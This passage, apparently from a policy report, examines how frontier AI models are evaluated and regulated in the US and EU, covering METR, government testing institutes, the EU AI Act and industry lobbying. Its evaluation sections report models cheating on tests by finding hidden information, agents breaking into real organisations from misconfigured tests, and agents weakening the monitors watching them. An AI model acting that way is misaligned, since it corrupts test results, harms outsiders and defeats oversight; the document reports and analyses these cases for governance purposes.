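The shortage also makes it hard to keep evaluators and companies apart. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. In April 2026 the American government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run its centre, then pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Hiring from industry risks a revolving door, a common route to regulatory capture, but refusing to do so would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A ban on returning to the industry for some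 years, like the one De Chiara and Schwarz model, would more directly target the temptation to go easy on a future employer, though it would also put off some applicants.

There is still no agreement on who should pay private evaluators. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He wants a business model that can support a whole field of evaluators. METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for model use. Donors could pay for the tokens, but they could not provide access to an unreleased model.

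### Access before release

In May 2026 the American centre, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers find out whether a model that refuses to write an attack program is able to write one. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer.

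Private evaluators often get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR. It narrowed its work to fit, but then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

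Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that turns down four days may get none, while the company can go ahead with its release. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

A government institute can face the same problem despite its money and expertise. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards that stop its GPT-5.5 model from helping with cyberattacks. It also said that external testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious workaround. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly test that final version, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

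That is slightly too strong, because the external testers' results are some evidence. But OpenAI ran those campaigns and reported the results. The British institute was the only tester that did not work for OpenAI, and what it had learned from earlier versions could not show whether the fix worked, because a small change to a filter can close one gap and open another.

The British institute evidently knew how to do the check that it missed, which makes the omission more frustrating. Transformer describes the institute's expertise as immense, and other evaluators rely on its tools. METR's Hawk software, for example, helps run tests built on its evaluation framework.

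### What happens when a company declines

The American and British institutes need developers' permission to test models before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American centre's agreements with developers as voluntary, and OpenAI and other companies also choose to let the British institute test their models. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither institute has the legal power to demand access to a model. If a company declines, the institute can wait for the release and test the version available to customers, with the safeguards on and without the company's internal records.

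METR's record shows how much its evaluations depend on developers' consent. A list in METR's *Featured Research* covers 15 evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. METR did the other three without any company's involvement, and all three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose developers had published the weights for anyone to download. METR therefore had the developer's cooperation for every closed American model it evaluated on the list.

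Companies have let private evaluators see a good deal. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It concluded, as its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing. A government institute limited to released models could hardly have investigated this.

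Six METR employees have also worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In November, METR published a heavily redacted study reporting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company.

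The American government has strong powers over AI companies, but the centre does not hold them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models, SAN reports. The department lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after deciding that the company had dealt with the security concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. An order like this can keep a model off the market, and the threat of one might persuade a company to cooperate with a test. But such an order does not give the centre a right to examine models that have not yet raised concerns.

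The government can also put pressure on developers as a customer. According to NIST, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. A developer that refused a test might lose federal sales. This is second-party assessment, and it gives the government no leverage over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

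### The American centre's changes of name, leader and mandate

The American centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It has since been renamed twice, and three people have led it in 2026 alone.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Trump administration renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| April 2026 | Burns becomes director and leaves within days; Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Department of Energy, replaces him |
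| May 2026 | The centre announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | Officials tell it to stop publishing assessments of models and to take down that announcement |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns after three months; NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head |
| August 2026 | Congress begins to ask why the centre has stopped publishing |
| October 2026 | The centre is using its present name, and the White House plans to move three of its senior officials |
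| November 2026 | Raman is still acting head, and the centre has no permanent one |

The centre's latest name follows an executive order, described in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The loss of leaders probably matters more than the new name. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Raman took over while continuing to run NIST, so the centre has had only a part-time director since July.

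Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. The instruction was to apply while the government carried out an executive order that gave security officials a larger role in evaluating models. The centre continued its work inside government. It still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in October it and two security agencies issued guidance on AI incidents.

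By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a dispute between officials explains the halt better than regulatory capture does on the available evidence, although the public now learns less about the industry's products. OpenAI had argued for preserving the centre's power and giving it more resources, while Cairncross and his allies wanted more control for themselves. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it, but nothing in the report shows that he or any company asked for the halt.

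OpenAI may have supported the centre partly out of self-interest. A company would probably prefer a civilian centre that tests by agreement to security officials who might delay a release. The centre may do valuable work and still appeal to companies partly because it has no power to stop them.

Anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre attention and money. A White House official said the reason for the request was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

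Nobody has produced evidence that anyone altered a finding. But if the centre publishes nothing about American models, outsiders have no report to compare with a company's claims or another evaluator's results. In the leniency model, that makes d, the chance that someone exposes a softened conclusion, very small for a public body too.

The centre's official mandate adds to the worry. NIST lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks, but also makes the centre industry's main point of contact in government. The centre must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to secure American dominance of international standards. A bad finding about an American model could embarrass the industry the centre has to promote abroad. Its known public assessments in 2026 covered Chinese models such as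 GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it can criticise without harming American industry.

### What the tests can measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. People with the right skills first do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is

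p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. With H at 4 hours and b at 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year, from 4 hours to 32, for example. Tasks that test today's models well may include almost none hard enough for next year's. METR had few tasks long enough for the newest models. If only five tasks exceed a model's horizon, one extra success raises its score on them by 20 percentage points.

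Cheating causes a different problem. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly looked up hidden information that could help it pass difficult tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave three estimates of the model's time horizon, one for each way of scoring cheating. To see why the scoring matters, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three.

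| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | Below 16 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 4 of 7, or 57% | Above 16 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Well above 16 hours |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts may remove the hardest tasks, where cheating is most likely. Publishing all three results, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice. A company that reported only the number it preferred could mislead readers without inventing any data.

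In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. This addresses the shortage of long tasks, but people had completed the original tasks, while the length of the new ones is only an estimate. The models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. If that result holds up, evaluators who are short of staff cannot yet rely on the models to design evaluations for them.

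Scoring only the end result can hide serious errors. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent would get full marks on a test that checks only whether the booking exists, even if it made a huge mistake on the way. The evaluator has to examine every step, which is slow when an agent works for days and even harder when hundreds work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

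The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that results may reveal little about behavior outside the test setting, but he also sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

### Evaluations that harmed outsiders

To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, an evaluator has to let it try. The evaluator therefore needs facilities that prevent theft of the model and stop it from attacking anyone outside. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, and at least one other attack has also escaped a test environment.

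On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic and its evaluation contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the live internet even though the models' instructions described an offline simulation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts that one model published a malicious software package, which a security company and 14 other systems installed.

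These incidents are much better evidence about the evaluators than about whether the models would knowingly attack a stranger, since the models had been given reason to think that the targets were fictional. Two specialist organisations each had a chance to notice that the machines were online. Hiring a contractor added expertise, but it also let each side assume that the other had checked.

The TechRadar article, by a founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By the author's own tally the real number is probably above 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached somebody outside the company. Mitiga sells security services and so benefits from alarm about such attacks, but the individual delays that the article lists are specific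 enough to check:

- One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days.
- OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened.
- Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

During those months, the people whose systems an agent had entered may not have known to look for damage. Outside evaluators could not take the incidents into account when they judged whether the companies' controls worked. A company may need time to establish what happened, but it also has a reason to delay longer than necessary when the news is embarrassing.

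Independent evaluators can have security failures too. METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had tried twice to get into its systems earlier in the year. In one attempt, in March, the attackers stole a key for running publicly available models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR also found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. That is reassuring, but METR was checking itself, and the companies' delays show how long such an incident can go unnoticed.

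In October 2026 the American centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling these incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out. Under the practices, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's set-up. They should let test machines contact only a short list of approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and should not start until the organisation's leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment. Such a list could have stopped the attacks in Anthropic's tests, even without clearing up the misunderstanding with Irregular, by keeping the test machines from reaching a stranger's network.

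The practices also recommend independent external auditors, but a developer can ignore all ten. The TechRadar article objects that the practices are written for the companies running the tests and offer little to the victims. It advises potential victims to keep their own records of what agents do on their systems, out of the agents' reach, because agents have sometimes weakened the monitors meant to watch them. An auditor could also compare these records with the developer's logs to check its account. A developer can redact or lose its own logs, but it doesn't control those of the company its agent broke into.

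## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, industry-written standards and the AI Office

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models and to test the models itself. The British and American institutes lack this power. But the law that grants it, the AI Act of 2024, also lets companies approve most high-risk AI systems themselves, and industry employees help write the standards that companies can follow.

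### Two routes to approval

The Act's "high-risk" systems include AI used for sensitive decisions in areas such as hiring, school admissions and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites an estimate that 10% to 15% of all AI systems are high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must establish that it meets requirements for such things as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

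One route is internal control, a form of self-certification set out in Annex VI of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks the technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation.

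Under the other route, in Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an outside assessor that a national government has authorised, and the provider can usually choose which one to use.

| System | Route under the 2024 text | Does an outsider review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration, courts, critical infrastructure | Internal control | No |
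| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied approved standards | The provider's choice | Only if the provider wants it |
| Biometrics, where approved standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body | Yes |
| AI built into regulated products | The route in that product's own law | Depends on the product |

Under the rule on biometrics, a face-recognition company needs an outside assessor while no approved standards exist, but may assess itself once they do. If a system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside review, a public supervisor acts as the notified body (SpringLex, 2024), so the provider cannot look for a lenient one. The European Commission's *Article 43* page says that amendments in 2026 changed the article that assigns these routes, so some details may differ by the time the duties begin.

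### How a hiring tool reaches the market

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates.

1. The company checks the Act's list of high-risk uses and finds recruitment on it.
2. It considers the exception in Article 6. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person to assess. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants by their personal data is very likely to be profiling.
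3. It carries out the three checks in Annex VI. If the tool selects women at only 75% of the rate for men, the company's own staff decide whether they have done enough about it.
4. It signs a declaration that the tool complies, adds the CE mark that European products carry, enters the tool in an EU database and starts selling.

Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can investigate a hiring tool later, but no outsider has to examine it before employers use it. New York City requires employers to get an outside audit of some hiring tools, whereas the EU makes the company that built the tool and holds the data responsible for assessing it.

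Suppose another company's software only converts CVs into a common layout. The company can probably declare the software not high-risk. Under the 2024 text, it must write down its reasons before selling the software, show them to any national authority that asks, and register the software in the EU database. These rules are better than New York's, under which an employer that exempts itself leaves no record. But a provider that wrongly thinks its software isn't on the list would register nothing.

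### How a standard comes to count as compliance

The Act's requirements are vague. For example, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The EU relies on technical standards to fill such gaps.

1. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for AI. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN.
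2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards.
3. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national body. The national bodies then vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the result. If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the document a "harmonised standard".
5. A provider that follows the harmonised standard benefits from a presumption that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

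An authority can still challenge the product, but it has to overcome the presumption that the product complies. Most companies will therefore probably follow the standards, although they can prove compliance in another way.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the drafting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could carry out every step a standard prescribes for finding bias and still sell a harmful system. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also said that standards tend to specify a process rather than a result, which makes it harder to enforce a result. The EU's audits of online platforms had the same weakness on systemic risk.

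### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to compile one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from sources such as conference pages.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
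| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. The group counted consultants with industry because they need not reveal their clients, and some of its sources suspected large companies of paying them to gain a voice in more countries. The group could not confirm every membership, and the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts above 200. A LinkedIn search may also find consultants more easily than civil servants, because consultants can win business by advertising such work, though the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

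In that response, from January 2025, the Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called it "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that in a questionnaire from the committee's own group on inclusiveness, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a members' platform, so outsiders can't check them. Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independents, corporations would account for only 38% of the people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list.

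A head count is a poor measure of influence. One anonymous member of a national committee told the group that at most five people there wrote the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". These claims are hard to verify, but the evidence about the national committees, which decide how each country votes, is firmer because a few publish their membership lists. Industry held more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, while civil society held two of the 89 places on the British committee.

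The Commission replies that writing these standards takes industry's technical expertise, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument for having industry's engineers on the committee, but a weak one for keeping their employers secret. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. In April 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions about transparency still needed answers (letter reproduced in European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

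People with ties to business have also complained about the balance. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports unequal participation and influence in the committees. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, so he may be thinking mainly of smaller firms. Small Business Standards, which represents those firms, does hold an important post as leader of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives that organisation and its counterparts for consumers, workers and the environment about €4.2 million a year in total for all their standards work. Five large technology companies spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, another research group critical of corporate power.

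Large companies have lost at least one important argument over the standards. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they pushed hard for the EU to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the international definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. By then, the dispute had delayed work on that requirement by more than a year.

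### The Code of Practice and outside evaluation

Frontier models come under separate rules. The Act calls them general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. This threshold is a tenth of California's. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce their risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

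*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act, but the Act itself does not require an outside evaluation.

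The Code went through drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed independent assessment as one of 16 safety and security commitments, with an exception for models that could be deemed sufficiently safe. The final version has ten such commitments, partly because the drafters merged some, and it still requires outside evaluation, now in an appendix. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions.

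The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a comparison the developer makes itself. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The new model must also score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, though the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A model well ahead of all its predecessors should not qualify, so the exception suits a cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship.

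The second exception covers a developer that searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model. Some exception is reasonable, since even METR struggles to hire enough researchers. But a developer could also make its search fail by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

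On a literal reading, a developer could use one exception to qualify for the other. Suppose it finds no evaluator for model A, completes its own assessment, reports to the AI Office and releases the model. Model A can then serve as a reference model, and if model B is no more dangerous than A, B needs no outside evaluation either. Models released before the Code's publication can also be reference models, even if no outsider evaluated them.

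When outside evaluators take part, the Code gives them better terms than many get now. The evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. The developer must provide adequate access, computing power and staff support, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI, a signatory, gave SecureBio four days with Astra. The short window doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to satisfy the Code.

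The Code is also stricter than California's SB 53 about some incidents. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody is hurt.

### Companies' access to the drafting

The drafting of the Code included dedicated workshops for developers of general-purpose models with the expert chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory notes that other groups were not present. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

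In a confidential lobbying paper that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes, Meta called the second draft of the Code of Practice "regulatory overreach". Another lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which appears in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission opposing the Code.

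In an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged in a complaint that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

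The Commission had a legitimate reason to meet the developers separately, because it wanted them to sign a voluntary code and needed to know what they would accept and what was technically possible. But its need for their signatures also gave the developers bargaining power, since a code that nobody signed would have been a public failure. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* reports that in early July 2025 the Commission was still holding workshops to persuade them to sign. Days earlier, more than 40 academics and organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, had urged the Commission to resist industry pressure.

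### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to fix problems and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

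It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers well. The Commission told the ombudsman that five officials from the office's compliance unit follow the work on standards, and that about a dozen officials from several departments reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and has appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Part-time advisers can help design and interpret tests, but full-time staff still have to run them. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to models or incidents that a company has not disclosed.

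The office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

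Mondaq calls the AI Office's requests for information legally binding, but there is some doubt about how binding the first ones were. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company need not answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a developer that ignored one would risk a fine.

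On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents by telling developers to "get their house in order". He warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but he did not announce an order to do so. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission would also have to consider the American government's reaction, since President Trump had recently threatened the EU over its fine on Google under another law.

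### The delay to the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The company with the ranking software therefore has 16 more months to assess its product. The package also bans, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

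The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but by February 2026 it had not approved any, and it told the ombudsman that it was concerned. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new timetable that strictly limits the time for resolving comments. Kilian and colleagues argue that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. Small companies would probably have struggled most if the duties had begun on time, because they have fewer lawyers to work out what a vague requirement means.

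The EU had alternatives to a delay. Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, and the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. The Commission said in February that it had no plans to write any at that stage, though it might issue guidance.

### Whether industry captured the Code or the timetable

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a specific public interest. For the Code, that interest could be independent evaluation of every new frontier model before release. Meta's paper and the workshops show that companies wanted weaker rules and had a chance to argue for them.

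The evidence does not prove that the drafters moved the Code away from that interest, or that lobbying made them do so. A developer could exploit the exceptions in the final Code, but it still requires outside evaluation, which most developers did not have to arrange before. The third draft followed heavy lobbying against the second, but the lobbying may not have caused the exception for safe models. The drafters' notes, the workshop minutes and the companies' comments on each version could help to settle this.

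The delay clearly favoured industry, because providers gained at least a year without the duties. Its effect on the public is harder to judge. The delay harmed the public interest if that means protection from biased hiring tools as early as possible, but the public may have lost little if vague duties would have led mostly to hurried paperwork.

The cause of the delay is also unproved. Late standards are enough to explain it, and some lateness was likely because nobody had written harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the committee to keep work with international bodies, where industry is stronger. The long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with that suspicion, but it would also be expected if the companies sincerely preferred a single standard for every market.

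## Industry influence on American frontier AI law, 2024 to 2026

American AI companies have lobbied against state safety bills, asked Congress to override the ones that passed, and spent heavily on elections. The resulting state laws are weaker than the bills their sponsors first proposed. By December 2026, however, the industry had not achieved its main aim, a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Companies have also disagreed with one another, and Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign for stricter regulation.

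### Research on how companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, held in early 2024, about industry influence in the United States. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European and British policy specialists. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

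| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about how a company trained its model |
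| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and events |

These numbers measure how many of the specialists shared a concern, not how much each channel changed policy. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as an important channel, but one donation could still affect policy more than many dinners. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. No American rules for general-purpose AI were being enforced at the time, so there was little policy to compare with what companies had asked for. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that they had.

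In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues count 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and describe the situation as an emergency. The count is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but not that they succeed.

Public comments leave a better record than private meetings. When an American agency plans a rule, it generally has to invite comments and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined whether businesses use this process to gain an advantage by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. They collected comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared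 different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources in their public comments than any other kind of organisation. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

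This is only mildly reassuring, because the study measures citations, not knowledge. A developer's main advantage is what it knows about its own unreleased models, which it can describe in a comment without citing anything. Trade associations, which typically represent industry, also cited more legal and government sources than businesses did, so companies may rely on them to supply some of the evidence. The study could not test whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the requests have not led to a rule. It also covers only federal agencies, whereas state legislatures wrote the main American laws on frontier AI.

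### Lobbying, election spending and changes of job

Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. These figures predate most of the fights over frontier AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), policy analysts said in May 2026 that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would override state laws.

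Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports their funding before election day, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* covers their spending and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
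| Donors | Include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic gave half of the money |
| Funding | $125 million | $80 million |
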